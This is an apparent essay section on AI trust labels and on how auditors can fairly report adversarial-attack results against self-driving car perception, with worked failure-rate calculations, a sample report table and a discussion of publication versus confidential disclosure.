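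Other studies have found that certificates do increase trust. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), which surveyed 302 people, found that labels showing that an AI had been audited raised trust, especially when the stakes were high. Tausch and colleagues may have found no effect partly because their description of the certificate warned that it didn't ensure the adviser worked correctly, and because their participants had no real money at stake.

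The wording of a label may matter less than its source. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI. The choice of word didn't significantly change how people judged specific scenarios involving AI in cars. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, the two biggest reasons for greater trust seemed to be the authority responsible and people's own experience using a system.

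A certificate can also cause distrust by raising expectations that the product doesn't meet. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of a study called *Certified But Imperfect*, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, people trusted a certified AI more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how well the AI had worked. An unreliable AI disappointed people more if it had a certificate, and the disappointment lowered their trust. However, the certificate also led people using an unreliable AI to follow its correct advice more often.

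Tausch and colleagues found no clear sign that a failure did more damage to a certified AI than to an uncertified one, so this backlash may not be general. But the possibility is a good reason for a company not to advertise passing a narrow test as proof that nobody can fool its product. If it does, one video of a successful attack could discredit even the parts of the certificate that were true.

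### How a true figure can mislead

Suppose an auditor finds a sticker pattern that makes a car drive past a stop sign in 90% of attempts, and a newspaper reports that the car "fails 90% of the time". If an attacker has altered a sign on one trip in a million, the expected number of failures is

0.9 × 1 = 0.9 per million trips

A reader who applied the headline figure to every trip would expect 900,000 failures per million trips, a million times too many. The auditor's figure is the failure rate under attack, but a passenger wants to know the chance of failure on an ordinary trip.

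The figure may also describe only the AI component. If the model misreads the sign in 90% of attacks but only one misreading in five makes the car drive on, the expected number falls to 0.18 per million trips. In general,

failures per trip = a × s × c

where a is the share of trips that someone attacks, s is the attack success rate against the model, and c is the share of successful attacks that lead to a system-level failure.

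An auditor can measure s and c, but a depends on what attackers do. If somebody posts a printable version of the pattern online and the share of attacked trips rises to one in 10,000, expected failures rise from 0.18 to 18 per million trips, even though the car hasn't changed. A low figure today is poor evidence that the car will still be safe in a few years.

The average also doesn't show that attacks would affect some places more than others. One altered sign affects every vulnerable car that passes it. If 1,000 such cars use its junction each day, about 180 a day will fail to stop until somebody replaces the sign. This would hardly change the national average, but local drivers would be right to avoid the junction.

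Since nobody can predict a with much confidence, it may be more useful to calculate how high it would have to be to matter. Suppose the car already misses a stop sign on five trips in a million for ordinary reasons such as mud or low sun. Attacks would double that rate when

a = 5 / (0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 28 attacked trips per million

A regulator can then ask whether 28 attacked trips per million is plausible now, and whether it would be plausible after the pattern had spread. That is easier to judge than "90%" alone, and the auditor doesn't have to guess how many attackers there are.

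### What a fair report includes

A fair report gives readers the information they would need to avoid these mistakes. The table below shows what that could look like for an imaginary test of an emergency brake:

| What to report | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker knows the model's weights and can print any pattern on a pedestrian's jacket, but can't touch the car | Thinking the failure happens by chance, or that any patterned jacket causes it |
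| Number of trials | 300 independent simulated runs, each with a different scene | Treating a handful of runs as a precise rate |
| System-level effect | The detector missed the pedestrian in 270 runs, and the car failed to stop in 54 | Treating every wrong answer as a crash |
| Repair status | After retraining, the car failed to stop in 9 of 300 runs with a newly optimised pattern; 60% of cars have the update | Distrusting a repaired car, or trusting one that is still waiting for the update |
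| Comparison | Without an attack, the car failed to stop in 3 of 300 runs; last year's model, attacked in the same way, failed in 120 | Judging the product against perfection |

In the example, the car failed to stop in 18% of attacked runs. With 300 independent runs, the 95% range is about 14% to 23%, which the report should also give. If the auditor had seen two failures in only ten runs, the range would be about 3% to 56%, too wide to support a headline.

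How safe the AI appears can depend on which situations the report uses to compare it with human drivers. A human driver would easily see a pedestrian wearing a jacket whose pattern fools the AI, so the AI will look much worse if the report compares them only on attacked scenes. Over all journeys, a driver with the AI braking system may still hit far fewer people than a driver without it. Operators need the results on attacked scenes to decide what to repair. The public needs the results over all journeys to decide whether the system is worth having. A report that gives only one of these comparisons will encourage either too much distrust or too little.

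Freel and colleagues' results suggest putting the repair status next to the failure it concerns. If a report mentions repairs only at the end, they may raise trust simply because they come last. Similarly, an auditor who includes a photograph of a failure should state how many attempts it took to produce that failure, and preferably show a typical failed attack beside it.

A short warning about the failures the system can't detect is more useful to drivers than an attack success rate, and it limits their distrust to situations that warrant it.

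### Publication or confidential disclosure?

The strongest reason to publish results is that some of the people at risk have no other way to get them. Pedestrians, for example, can't demand the confidential report that a carmaker can demand from its supplier. Publication also lets buyers compare products and gives companies a reason to repair weaknesses quickly. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation of AI to both companies' own assessments and direct government testing. Independent evaluation is much less useful to the public if the results stay secret.

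The main argument for confidentiality is that publication can increase the share of trips that someone attacks. Controlled disclosure, which keeps the working pattern out of the published report, reduces that risk but doesn't remove it. Attackers can still learn where to start from a general statement that printed jackets defeat a certain car.

Companies also have a legitimate worry about unequal disclosure. If one carmaker publishes an 18% failure rate and its rival has never tested its cars against attacks, the first company's cars may look more dangerous even if they are much safer. Honest companies would then have a reason to stop testing, or to commission weak tests that find nothing. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the same short summary for every product, with "not tested" where a result is missing.

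One compromise is to delay publication until a set deadline. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software commonly give the company about 90 days to repair them before publishing. Repairs to cars and medical devices can take longer, so the deadline might need to be longer too. There should still be one, because otherwise a company could keep a result secret indefinitely by never finishing the repair. If someone is already using the attack, users need a warning immediately, even if it alarms them, because they may be able to protect themselves.

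On balance, it seems best to give regulators and affected operators the full results immediately, publish a summary after the repair or the deadline, and keep the working adversarial pattern confidential while vulnerable products are in use. There is little direct evidence about how this would affect trust. A useful experiment would present the same audit result to people as a bare percentage, a full summary and a leaked document, then measure whether they still used the system when it was right.
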